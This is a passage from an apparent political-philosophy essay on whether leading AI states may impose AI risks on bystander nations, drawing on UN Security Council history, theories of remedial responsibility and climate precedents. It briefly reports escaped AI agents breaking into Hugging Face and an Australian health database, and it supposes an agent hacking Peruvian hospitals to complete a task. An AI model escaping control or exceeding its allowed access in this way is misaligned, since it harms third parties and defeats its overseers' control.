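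Signatories also may not be entirely free to choose. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the United States had drafted a letter telling dozens of countries they would lose their place in its coalition if they also joined China's framework. Qi and Yin write for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the story, but Reuters had seen the draft. If a government signed after receiving such a letter, its signature would show little more than that it preferred membership to exclusion.

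States could also confer the role through a vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly appointed the AI panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. So the Assembly can confer a role against the wishes of the world's strongest state, though in this case the role went to forty experts appointed to assess evidence.

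A similar majority for American or Chinese leadership would be good evidence of descriptive legitimacy but weaker evidence of consent to risk, because a majority can't simply consent for the minority. If 150 governments accepted the dangers of a new model and Bolivia refused, Bolivians would still be exposed. Requiring unanimity seems too strict, since one government could then block any activity with effects abroad, including ordinary aviation. A reasonable compromise is to let a majority approve modest risks under rules that protect everyone, but to give its approval less weight as the possible harm to dissenters grows.

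States could also delegate particular tasks. Iceland might ask an American institute to test models on its behalf and tell it which ones were dangerous. This would be a real conferral, and easy to withdraw, but it would cover only the testing. Iceland would not have agreed to bear the risks the models pose.

A defender of the present arrangement would probably appeal to the remaining option, long acquiescence. Loke writes that a great power's claimed responsibilities are legitimate only if other members of international society acquiesce in them, and acquiescence is a fairly low bar. International law also sometimes treats silence as acceptance. In 1962 the International Court of Justice awarded the temple of Preah Vihear to Cambodia, largely because Thailand had received a map in 1908 showing the temple on the Cambodian side, asked for more copies, and failed to object for decades.

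The Thai government had the map, could see from it what it stood to lose, and had every opportunity to complain. Bystander states are in a much worse position with frontier AI. Laboratories keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so foreign governments often don't know what risks they face. The technology has also been dangerous for only a few years, and many of these governments have used that time to ask for more say in how the world governs it.

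Silence can be hard to interpret even when governments know exactly what is at issue. In the vote on the AI panel, 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no position, and they should not be counted as supporters of either side. Ukraine's abstention could be mistaken for indifference, but its delegate supported the panel and objected to an expert whom Russia had nominated.

Buying AI services doesn't show that a state accepts the risk either, because refusing to buy would not remove it. A woman who lives downstream from a chemical plant and buys its paint would still live downstream if she stopped. Her purchase shows that she wants paint at that price, and perhaps that she accepts the risk of using it at home, but not that she accepts the risk of a spill. Having few alternatives also weakens consent. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes many countries as dependent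 on technologies they "neither develop nor fully control", with a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and Chinese models they can download.

A health ministry in Kenya that buys an American chatbot has arguably accepted the risk that the chatbot will give some patients bad advice, but not the risk that the same company will lose control of a more powerful system. The ministry probably has no authority to accept that second risk on behalf of Kenyans.

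Consent would mean more if bystander states could refuse together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that as a group they can preserve some real choice. A bloc that could withhold markets, minerals or chip-making equipment could ask for terms, and its agreement would then be worth citing. The UN dialogue can't bind either leading AI state, but a government that believed it had the world's acceptance could ask other states to confirm it at the dialogue's second session, in New York in May 2027.

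## Permanent membership of the UN Security Council as a written grant of responsibility

The UN Charter contains an older and broader grant than the NPT's. All 193 UN members have accepted the Charter, which lists the privileged states by name and uses the word "confer". It is a good starting point for a defender of AI privileges who wants a precedent for giving great powers special rights along with special duties.

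### The seats, the duty and the veto

Under Article 23 of the UN Charter, the Security Council has fifteen members. The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain sit permanently, and the General Assembly elects the other ten to two-year terms. When governments choose those ten, they are supposed to consider first how much each candidate has contributed to international peace. Nobody applies this test to the permanent five. They can't lose their seats by performing badly, and all five must ratify any change to the Charter.

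In Article 24 of the Charter, UN members confer on the Security Council "primary responsibility" for maintaining international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. The stated purpose is to let the organisation act promptly and effectively. In Article 25, they also agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Formally, this responsibility belongs to the whole Council, so Latvia shares it during its current two-year term. The Charter doesn't give the five permanent members a separate responsibility.

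The UN Charter gives the permanent members a stronger vote. Under Article 27, any nine members can decide a procedural matter, but every other decision needs nine votes including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". This power is known as the veto, though the Charter does not use the word. In practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision, so only a vote against counts as a veto.

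A single veto can stop sanctions, a peacekeeping mission, an authorisation to use force, an official investigation or the admission of a new member to the UN, but it can't stop the Council from meeting. In January 2022 Russia objected to a public meeting about its troops near Ukraine and lost the procedural vote by ten to two, with three abstentions.

Article 27 also places one limit on self-protection by requiring a state that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. The rule doesn't cover sanctions or force, and Council members have largely stopped observing it. The last clear case of compliance was in 1960, when Argentina did not vote on its complaint that Israeli agents had kidnapped Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires.

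### What the smaller states were told in 1945

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled the voting rule at Yalta in February 1945, two months before fifty states met in San Francisco to write the Charter. Evatt, the Australian foreign minister who led the opposition to the rule, was willing to accept a great-power veto on the use of force but objected to a veto on conciliation. He saw no good reason, for example, to let one great power stop the Council from helping two small countries settle a border dispute.

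The smaller states gave the sponsors of the conference 23 questions about how far the veto would reach. The sponsors (the three Yalta powers and China) replied on 7 June in a joint statement, which France supported. They justified the veto by arguing that, because of the "primary responsibilities of the permanent members", the five could not be expected to act on a decision they had opposed. Article 24 gives the responsibility to the Council, but the sponsors treated it as belonging mainly to the five, presumably because they would supply most of the troops.

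That argument is much weaker for conciliation, which requires no troops, than for sending armies. The sponsors therefore also argued that even an investigation could begin a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement, so the veto had to apply from the start. They pointed out that the Council of the League of Nations had generally needed unanimity among all its members, so the new rule let fewer states block a decision. They also asked the conference not to assume that the five permanent members would wilfully use the veto to obstruct the Council.

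The sponsors also made clear that there would be no UN without the veto. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, told the smaller states that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up a copy in front of them. Evatt's amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, and the voting rule passed by 30 to 2, with 15 abstentions in each vote.

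The smaller states signed because most of them had watched the League fail without the United States, and an unequal organisation that included the great powers seemed better than an equal one that didn't. In return, Evatt and his allies won the General Assembly a broad right to discuss anything within the scope of the Charter. The Charter also provided for a conference to review its terms, which opponents of the veto could treat as a second chance, but no such conference has ever taken place.

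The smaller states' acceptance of the Charter is much stronger evidence of conferral than silence would be, because they had the text, asked detailed questions about it and voted. But they accepted the veto in order to have an organisation at all, so their signatures are weak evidence that they thought it fair. The great majority of today's members joined later and had to accept the Charter as it stood.

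### How the five have used it

The Soviet Union and then Russia have cast well over a hundred vetoes, and the United States more than eighty, all of them since 1970. Britain has cast about thirty, and China and France roughly twenty or fewer each. Neither Britain nor France has used the veto since December 1989. Counts differ slightly depending on whether they include closed votes.

Defenders of the bargain can point out that the Council has still adopted more than 2,800 resolutions. The League of Nations lost Germany, Japan and Italy, while no permanent member has ever left the UN, even when condemned by the others. It's hard to know how much of this is due to the veto, but the United States probably would not have stayed for eighty years if nine other countries could give it orders.

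The totals leave out the drafts that diplomats never put to a vote because they expected a veto, and they don't show what the five permanent members have used the veto for. Many of the early Soviet vetoes kept out new members, and more than half of the American ones have shielded Israel. The most damaging cases for the theory of special responsibility are those in which a permanent member protected itself. Britain and France vetoed a call for restraint over Suez in 1956, while preparing to attack Egypt. In 1986 the United States vetoed a draft asking it to comply with an International Court of Justice judgment that it had broken the law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua. In February 2022, while its own ambassador was chairing the Council, Russia vetoed a draft deploring its invasion of Ukraine.

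These cases don't fit the reason the sponsors gave in 1945 for wanting a veto, which was that nobody should be able to make them fight wars they opposed. The 1986 draft called on the United States to stop something it was doing, not to send troops anywhere.

### Attempts to attach duties to the privilege

Since the five permanent members won't give up the veto, reformers have mostly tried to establish duties governing its use. In 2001 an international commission on humanitarian intervention proposed that permanent members should not veto majority-supported action against mass killing when their own vital interests were not involved. Campaigners later called this the "responsibility not to veto", turning the 1945 language of responsibility into a reason for restraint. The idea has changed the debate more than the law. In 2012 five small states, including Switzerland and Singapore, proposed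 a General Assembly resolution making a similar request but withdrew it under pressure from the permanent members.

In 2013 France took up the idea that the five permanent members should voluntarily and collectively suspend the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and two years later it launched a joint declaration with Mexico. In the version that Laurent Fabius, then the French foreign minister, had proposed, fifty states could ask the UN secretary-general to determine that such a case existed, but the pledge would not apply where a permanent member's vital interests were at stake. More than a hundred states support the declaration, but France is the only permanent member among them.

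In 2015, a group of smaller states led by Liechtenstein wrote a code of conduct for all Council members, elected and permanent. Those who sign promise not to vote against a credible draft meant to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Britain and France have signed, but they gave up little by doing so, since neither had cast a veto for a quarter of a century. The United States, Russia and China, which still use the veto, have not signed.

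Resolution 76/262 of April 2022 has achieved the most, probably because it doesn't depend on a promise from the five permanent members. Whenever one of them casts a veto, the General Assembly must debate the matter within ten working days, unless it is already meeting on it in an emergency session. The vetoing state is first on the list of speakers but doesn't have to attend, and the Assembly can't overturn the veto.

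China and Russia were the first to face such a debate, in June 2022, after vetoing new sanctions on North Korea. Both sent speakers to defend their votes. But vetoes haven't become rarer under the procedure. Permanent members blocked one draft in 2021 and seven in 2024, though wars in Ukraine and Gaza explain much of that increase, and nobody can say how many vetoes there would have been without the resolution. A permanent member that casts a veto now has to expect a public argument, which is a real but fairly small burden.

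None of these measures was written to address AI. The first three concern atrocities, so they wouldn't cover a laboratory losing control of a model. An exception for vital interests would also be easy to invoke for a technology that both leading AI states consider essential to their security. Only resolution 76/262 applies to vetoes on any subject.

### The briefing of 23 September 2026

France held the Council's rotating presidency in September 2026 and used it to convene ministers on AI and international security. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The Council had considered AI before, and the United Nations listed a briefing on it as a signature event of the American presidency in December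 2024.

OpenAI's escaped agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. On the day the ministers met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, briefed the Council along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. According to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, all four wanted countries to have common arrangements for reporting or disclosing AI incidents. This modest request would help bystander states learn of dangers and prepare for them.

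France first had to justify discussing AI in the Council. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI is a matter of peace and security because it gives more people access to dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the arrival of atomic power. He concluded that the international community "must now regulate AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council...*).

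The United States disagreed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new global structure. He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

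Kratsios did offer other countries a share in the benefits of American technology, much as the NPT offered peaceful nuclear technology. But the NPT also put the great powers' obligations in writing, and Kratsios ruled out the kind of structure in which anyone might write down such obligations for AI.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he described AI as the common wealth of humanity, asked for developing countries to have a greater voice and opposed exclusive blocs that force countries to take sides. He also called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. This is almost the opposite of the American position on which forum to use. It also suits a state with a veto, because China could block any binding Council decision it disliked. But China would have less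 control over the broader UN process Fu recommended, so the position isn't merely self-serving.

Russia's deputy ambassador accepted that people must keep control of AI, but wanted each state to set its own controls. 尚 and 谭 (2026) add in another Xinhua report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, that he wanted any dialogue to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. A consensus rule would give every participant something like the veto Russia already has in the Council. It would protect Bolivia from being outvoted, but also let the state creating a risk refuse any limit on that risk.

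Britain's position seems to have become more demanding within a year. According to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*, David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, said at the Council's debate on AI in September 2025 that the only way forward was "resilience". In 2026 the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global standards to make AI development safe. He told the Council that the heads of AI companies were right to warn that governments could not leave the prevention of disaster to them.

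Miliband planned to pursue those standards through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027. In an answer of 27 November, recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister promised to make AI central to that presidency but left the details for later. Although Britain has a veto on the Council, it apparently thought it would make more progress through the G20, which includes India, Japan, Germany and South Korea, none of which has a permanent seat on the Council.

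The meeting was a briefing, so it created no binding obligations. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that two months later Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking the Council to help establish common baselines for frontier AI and independent oversight of its risks.

### How much of this carries over to AI

A defender of AI privileges might argue that the world has already put these five states in charge of international security, and that AI is now part of international security. The second claim is quite plausible. The Council has addressed non-military threats before, and in 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace. Liberia, which suffered badly in that outbreak and now holds an elected seat, agreed with France about AI. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International,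 2026) reports that Liberia's ambassador considered any technology that affects war and sovereignty to be "squarely within the purview of the Council".

But this extends the Council's duty without giving it a right to produce new dangers. The Charter's ban on aggressive force applies to the five permanent members as it does to every other member state. The veto protects them from enforcement, but a diplomat with immunity who drives drunk has still broken the law, even though the host country can't prosecute him. Likewise, the veto doesn't give the permanent members permission to impose risk.

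The UN's founders could not have meant permanent membership as a licence to run technological risks on a global scale. They signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test, and most of them did not know that any state was about to acquire a bomb that could destroy a city.

The membership doesn't fit either, because only two of the five permanent members are leading AI states. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, found some irony in such a fast-moving technology being debated by a Council whose permanent membership still reflects 1945. If a permanent seat brought a right to impose AI risks, France and Russia would have that right as fully as the United States, and hardly anyone defending American or Chinese privileges wants to claim that. If the right came from strength in AI instead, the Charter would be irrelevant to it, because no state received its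 permanent seat for its AI capability.

The veto may matter most when other states want to investigate a danger. In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a resolution reaffirming that no state may put nuclear weapons in orbit. American officials believed Russia was developing such a weapon, which Russia denied. Thirteen members voted for the draft, China abstained and Russia vetoed it, arguing that it should have covered all weapons in space. Whether or not that objection was sincere, the state under suspicion could decide the outcome by itself.

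Australia could find itself in a similar position over AI if it asked the Council to investigate how an American company's agent got into its health database. Under the sponsors' statement of 1945, an investigation is subject to the veto, so the United States could block it. Australia could argue that the United States was party to a dispute and had to abstain, but the Council has neglected that rule since 1960. If the United States did cast a veto, the General Assembly would debate it within ten working days, using the broad right of discussion that Evatt helped to win. Australia could put its case there but would not get the investigation.

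## Causation, capacity and benefit as grounds of responsibility for AI risk

Even if Australia failed to get its investigation, the United States might still owe it something, because people can owe things that nobody assigned to them. A driver who knocks down a cyclist, for example, has to stop and help. A leading AI state might likewise owe something to the people it endangers, whether or not other states have given it a role.

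This would help with step 1 of the argument for AI privileges, because the leading AI states would then bear special duties without anyone's recognition. It is much less clear whether this would help with step 2, which turns duties into privileges.

### Miller's links

David Miller, a political philosopher at Oxford, uses *remedial responsibility* to mean a special duty to put a bad situation right, which falls on some agents more than on others. In a passage quoted by his critic Thom Brooks, Miller says he wants a theory of it because it is "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when somebody could relieve it, and we therefore have to hold somebody responsible for doing so.

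The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* lists the links Miller looks for between an agent and people who need help: the agent may be morally responsible for their situation, have caused it, have benefited from it, be able to help, or share ties of community with them. Miller also distinguishes merely causing an outcome from what he calls outcome responsibility. A man who breaks a vase while dancing is responsible for that outcome, but if somebody shoves him into the vase, he is only part of the causal chain.

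Outcome responsibility doesn't require blame. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, describes a polluter who pours waste into a river with no reason to think it harmful. If the waste turns out to have caused lasting damage, he isn't to blame, but he still has to clean it up or compensate the victims. Miller allows exceptions where the causal connection is very indirect, or where the process also brought large benefits to the wider community.

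No one link always takes priority. Collins's *Distributing States' Duties* adapts Miller's example of an injured mountaineer. If he may need carrying, the strongest member of the team should go down with him. If the injury is minor, his closest friend might be a better choice, and if a teammate caused it, she might owe it to him to go. The links can also add up: a teammate who is strong, caused the injury and is his sister has three reasons to help. The burden of helping matters too, because we can probably ask more of someone at fault than of a bystander who is merely capable.

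Responsibility based on capacity falls on whoever is most able to help, such as the strongest swimmer on a beach where a child is drowning. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019) quotes Miller's warning that this idea blends how effective someone's help would be with how much they would have to sacrifice. In AI, the state that can help most effectively is not necessarily the one that would sacrifice least. The United States could stop a dangerous training run on its territory more effectively than anyone else, but it might lose some of its lead over China. Peru would sacrifice almost nothing by banning frontier training, but the ban would have almost no effect.

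Brooks objected in *Cosmopolitanism and distributing responsibilities* (2002) that Miller's theory might let a state that caused suffering abroad escape the duty to relieve it, and that no international mechanism would enforce the duty. The worry about escape is much weaker if we separate who should help urgently from who should ultimately pay. Collins imagines five teenagers moving a bookcase when Tim, who is chatting instead of watching his feet, drops it on a passing child. All five should lift it off as fast as they can, but Tim should pay for most or all of the medical treatment. The worry about enforcement is harder to answer, and it applies to every theory of what states owe one another.

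### When many people contribute

Miller's causal links work best when someone can trace a harm to its source. The American philosopher Iris Marion Young focused more on harms that a whole system produces. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) discusses clothing factories where people work up to sixteen hours a day for very low wages. The retailer J.C. Penney alone bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. The factory owners could say, sometimes truthfully, that competitors would ruin them if they paid more.

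Young proposed a *social connection model*, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it. She contrasted this with a liability model, which identifies a culprit and treats the harm as a departure from acceptable normal conditions. In her model, normal practice may itself be the problem. The responsibility is mainly for future action, and people can meet it only by acting together. She still used the liability model for some cases, such as a manager who hires thugs to beat workers.

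AI companies also say that competition leaves them little choice, so Young's model fits them fairly well. The model is awkward for bystander states, because Young thought that victims share the responsibility too. Garment workers should organise where they can, and Peru should presumably secure its hospitals' computers and press for international rules. But Young thought that those with more power to change the system have more responsibility, and she later added privilege, interest in change and the ability to organise collectively as considerations.

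Spreading responsibility so widely could let the companies creating most of the risk avoid blame. The liability model should be usable more often in frontier AI than in the clothing trade, because frontier AI has a handful of leading developers rather than thousands of anonymous suppliers.

Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* that our duties to family, friends and strangers share a single source, other people's vulnerability to what we do. *The Vulnerability Principle* states his rule that we acquire special responsibilities to protect others to the extent that they depend on, or are specially vulnerable to, our choices. Bystander states are in this position with AI. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) notes that individual countries struggle to constrain AI's risks with their own rules, yet "no nation can remain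 unaffected".

*Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* raises the good objection that vulnerability may explain who should receive protection without explaining who should provide it. Goodin has a partial answer when the victims depend on one agent's choices. If only one company can switch off a runaway system, it's obvious who should do it. But when twenty governments could help, the victims' vulnerability doesn't determine which of them should.

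The ethical principle in *Special Responsibilities* fills this gap by assigning duties to those best able to protect the most vulnerable. Bukovansky and colleagues, who called their account initial and tentative, worked out general principles and then applied them to nuclear weapons, climate and finance, where the specific content of the principles differed. For AI, the principle would have the leading states attend first to places like rural clinics that can't recover from an attack on their own, even if a bank in London stood to lose more money.

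### Who should repair the hospitals?

Suppose an American company trains an AI agent on chips made in South Korea and sells access to customers worldwide. A customer in Spain asks the agent to collect hospital prices. To get them, the agent breaks into the computers of forty hospitals in Peru and damages their records so badly that the hospitals cancel operations for nine days. Some patients die, and restoring the systems will cost $60 million. Assume that the United States must answer for the company, although whether governments answer for private firms is a separate dispute.

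| Ground | Who owes repair |
|---|---|
| Causation | The United States; the Spanish customer slightly; South Korea barely |
| Moral responsibility | The United States, if the company or the government ignored signs of danger |
| Benefit | The United States; South Korea for its chip sales; paying customers slightly |
| Capacity | The United States, China and any other state with skilled engineers to spare |
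| Community | Peru, then perhaps its neighbours |
| Social connection | Everyone who takes part in the industry, but the United States most |
| Vulnerability | The United States, whose company endangered the patients, and Peru, whose health ministry they rely on |

The United States has a duty on nearly every ground, so we can tell who should pay most without deciding which theory is right. If the company had tested the agent thoroughly and nobody could have foreseen the break-in, the United States would not be to blame, but it would still be in the position of Miller's innocent polluter.

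South Korea's responsibility is harder to judge. The company might not have trained the agent without South Korean chips, but chips have many uses, and Miller's exception for very indirect causes probably applies. Whether South Korea owes anything for benefiting depends on what counts as the benefit, since it profited from the AI industry but gained nothing from the hospitals' trouble. The law on suppliers is also unsettled. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the local firm's liability is relatively clear, but the American supplier's isn't.

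China had nothing to do with the accident, but it has excellent engineers. If a Chinese team could restore the records in two days and an American team would need five, China should offer its team and Peru should let it in. The United States should then reimburse China.

When several grounds apply, Collins suggests dividing the cost among them according to their weight, then dividing each portion among the people to whom that ground applies. Collins meant this method for sharing a state's costs among its citizens, but the arithmetic also works for states. Suppose the cost is $60 million, causation counts twice as much as capacity, and the United States is treated as the sole cause. The United States then bears the full $40 million assigned to causation. If the United States and China are equally capable, they split the $20 million assigned to capacity, so the United States pays $50 million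 in total and China pays $10 million.

If capacity counts twice as much as causation, China's bill doubles to $20 million for an accident it had no part in. The method doesn't determine which weights are correct, and each government would have a reason to argue for the weights that suited it.

### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Climate negotiators have argued about these weights since 1992. The Rio Declaration of that year said that states have "common but differentiated responsibilities". It based the rich countries' larger share on both causation (the pressure their societies put on the environment) and capacity (the technology and money they command). The UN climate convention, opened for signature at the same conference, added the phrase "respective capabilities" and said that developed countries should take the lead.

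The United States accepted only part of this. In a statement at Rio, it acknowledged a "special leadership role" for developed countries, based partly on their wealth and expertise, but rejected any reading that implied liability. A powerful state has good reason to prefer capacity to causation as the ground of its responsibility, because capacity gives it a leading role without implying that it owes anything for harm it has caused. Leading AI states will probably have the same preference.

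The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries only. Earlier that year, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty unless developing countries also took on new commitments in the same period, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Kyoto's list of industrialised countries dated from 1992, so South Korea and Saudi Arabia had no targets however rich they became. China overtook the United States in annual emissions within a decade, although it had emitted far less over its history.

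Past and present causation now supported different answers. In *From Moral to Political Responsibility in a Globalized Age*, Beardsworth notes that China's leaders came to accept an obligation based on their current emissions, while India's could still refuse one by pointing to historical injustice. The Copenhagen conference of 2009 ended without a binding treaty. In *Globalizing Responsibility for Climate Change*, Vanderheiden called the question of who should pay the main obstacle to an effective climate regime. The Paris Agreement of 2015 largely avoided this question by letting every country set its own target. The decision adopting it also specified that the agreement's article on climate damage provided no basis for liability or compensation.

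Miller doubts that countries should be held liable for their old emissions. He argues that before about 1985 emitters had no good reason to know of the danger, and that their emissions alone would have warmed the world by no more than 1°C. Damage probably rises steeply with warming, perhaps suddenly at certain thresholds, so most of the harm comes from old emissions combined with later ones. He prefers a rule of equal sacrifice, under which countries that can keep their people out of poverty would cut emissions until each had given up the same amount of economic growth per head. Others reply that a country can be liable for harm it couldn't have foreseen, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

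Leading AI states and their AI companies can't plead ignorance of the risk in the way early emitters of greenhouse gases could. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### Risks that have not yet caused harm

Most of what bystanders fear from AI hasn't happened. Suppose a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, which is an expected toll of 1,000 deaths. If the company owes nothing until a disaster occurs, it will owe nothing 999 times out of 1,000 and be unable to pay the other time. Its duty therefore has to begin when it exposes people to the risk, and consist of things like reducing the danger, warning people and setting money aside. This fits a widespread view, described in *Distributing Responsibility* (Tadros 2020), that someone's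 responsibility for posing a threat affects how fair it is to make them bear the harm of averting it.

Nobody knows the probability of an AI disaster, so developers can't each be charged that probability multiplied by the damage, as an insurer would do. Tran calls this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks that people can put numbers on from uncertainties that they can't. Tran looks instead at pooled funds like those for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, which can pay victims without proof of fault, but doubts that states in an AI race would agree to one.

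Several developers can also create a danger together. If five laboratories each impose an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the combined chance is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. In a race, each can argue that if it stopped, a rival would build the same system a few months later, so its own contribution is close to zero. If all five are right, nobody is responsible for a danger of nearly 5 per cent, which can't be correct.

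Miller describes ten travellers crossing a desert who load their bags onto a single camel, which collapses under the ninth bag. The owners of the first eight bags can't excuse themselves by saying that the camel was fine when they finished, because anyone could have predicted the collapse and the order of loading was arbitrary. Miller thinks early carbon emitters were different, since they knew little about the danger or about what later generations would do. AI companies in 2026 know about both the danger and their rivals' plans, so they are much more like the travellers.

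After a disaster, investigators may be unable to tell whose model an attacker used. The Supreme Court of California dealt with a similar problem in 1980. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug that could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, but many companies made DES and Sindell couldn't identify which one had made her mother's. The court let her claim damages from the makers in proportion to their shares of the market. A fund for AI accidents could divide its costs in a similar way, though market share is a crude measure of how dangerous a model is.

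The other two grounds, capacity and benefit, don't require anyone to trace a cause. A state that can reduce the danger has a reason to do so now. Benefit can also apply now, since a company that skips a safety test saves money immediately while leaving everyone the test would have protected at greater risk.

### Why a duty is not a privilege

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished several things that people call a "right". If I have a duty to you, you have a *claim* against me. I have a *privilege* to do something if I have no duty to refrain from it. I have a *power* if I can change other people's claims. So if the United States has a duty to protect Peru from AI accidents, Peru has a claim against the United States. That claim adds to the claims Peru already had, and it doesn't cancel Peru's claim not to be endangered.

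Step 4 of the argument for AI privileges requires that the earlier claim no longer exist, and deciding how much danger Peruvians must accept would mean exercising a power over them. Miller's links neither remove that claim nor confer that power.

This is most obvious for causation, since it would be odd if endangering people earned a state the right to go on doing it. But climate policy has a practice quite like that, called *grandfathering*, which gives countries emission rights in proportion to what they already emit, so the heaviest polluters get the most. Hayward, in *Climate Change and Ethics*, treats the usual defence as a pragmatic one, that major polluters might accept no other deal. Grandfathering could also lock poorer countries into underdevelopment. An AI treaty that let today's leading companies continue while barring newcomers would have the same structure. Other states might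 reasonably sign it to get any limits at all, but signing wouldn't mean they agreed that the companies deserved their position.

Capacity is a more plausible source of authority. Beardsworth cites the legal philosopher Leslie Green, who argues that those with the effective capacity to solve a common problem have a duty to govern it, which includes making decisions for others. Hoover (2012), in *Reconstructing responsibility and moral agency in world politics*, finds a similar idea in the "responsibility to protect" doctrine. When a state can't or won't protect its own people, the duty passes to more capable outsiders, who may intervene.

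A duty brings some permissions with it, since it would be pointless to require people to do something and forbid them the means. A fire crew may break down a door to reach a fire. But as with the doctor in the crowd, the permission covers only the rescue. Beardsworth starts from Green's premise but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that when a government can't protect its people from a global danger by acting alone, its duty to them may require it to give up some control to international bodies.

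A defender of AI privileges could still appeal to Miller's exception for large benefits to the wider community. If frontier AI cures diseases in Peru, it seems right that the United States would owe Peru less compensation when something goes wrong. But the United States can't decide by itself that those benefits justify the risk to Peru, just as a power company that floods a valley can't decide by itself that the villagers' new electricity was worth their homes.

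The people who build an AI system usually know the most about it, so their advice on how to make it safer should count for a lot. They might tell the Peruvian government that another year of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But whether to wait also depends on how much Peruvians value getting the system's benefits a year earlier, and the builders have no special knowledge of what Peruvians would choose.

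## Whether a duty to manage order permits creating new global risks

Peru's claim not to be endangered isn't absolute. Airliners fly over Peruvian cities every day and any of them could crash into one, but few people think the airlines wrong everyone below. Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) treats freedom from risks that other people create as a *prima facie* right, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. If a great power's duty to manage order could override this right, the leading AI states might be permitted to impose AI risk on Peru after all.

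### Four arguments for permission

A defender of AI privileges could argue for this permission in four ways:

1. The role requires it. Police officers may use force that would be assault if anyone else used it, because nobody could keep order otherwise. Forest rangers even create new dangers on purpose, by lighting small fires on calm days so that a big one will have less to burn. If order now depends on having the best AI, the states in charge of order may build it.
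2. It is the lesser evil. Somebody will build the technology, and if a careful state holds back, a careless one will get there first and put everyone in more danger.
3. Everyone gains on balance. AI that cures diseases could save far more lives than it puts at risk, including lives in countries that had no part in building it.
4. Others run comparable risks on us. Every state exposes foreigners to something, such as coal smoke or a leaky virus laboratory. Americans put up with these risks, so foreigners should put up with American AI.

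Only the argument from the role depends on the leading AI states being great powers. The other three would apply equally well to Norway if it were the careful builder or if its AI cured diseases in Peru.

### What a role can permit

Arthur Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, examines what roles can justify through the career of Charles-Henri Sanson, whom Louis XVI appointed executioner of Paris. Sanson carried out executions for the king, then for the Revolution that killed the king, and executed each revolutionary faction as it lost power. If his office made killing permissible, all of these executions were permissible, whatever the victims had done. Applbaum concludes that institutions and their roles "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong.

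The word "ordinarily" allows exceptions, and police officers do seem to have permissions that the rest of us lack. A plausible explanation is that when somebody has to do something, a role can settle who should do it. If a man is attacking people with a knife, someone has to stop him, and it's safer to leave this to a few trained officers than to have everyone on the street try. The role determines who may use force, but the attack creates the permission to use it, so the permission ends when the man drops the knife.

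Suppose the world needed a dangerous AI system that could find and shut down runaway agents. A recognised role in managing order might then settle that the United States should build it rather than Norway, but the need for the system would have to be shown separately. Similarly, rangers may light fires to stop the forest from burning worse, but that doesn't justify a ranger lighting one because he wants a bigger fire than the ranger in the next valley.

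A permission on one issue might also not extend to another, since Bukovansky and colleagues justify special responsibilities issue by issue. So even if the great powers are permitted to keep nuclear weapons, they would need a separate argument to justify imposing AI risk.

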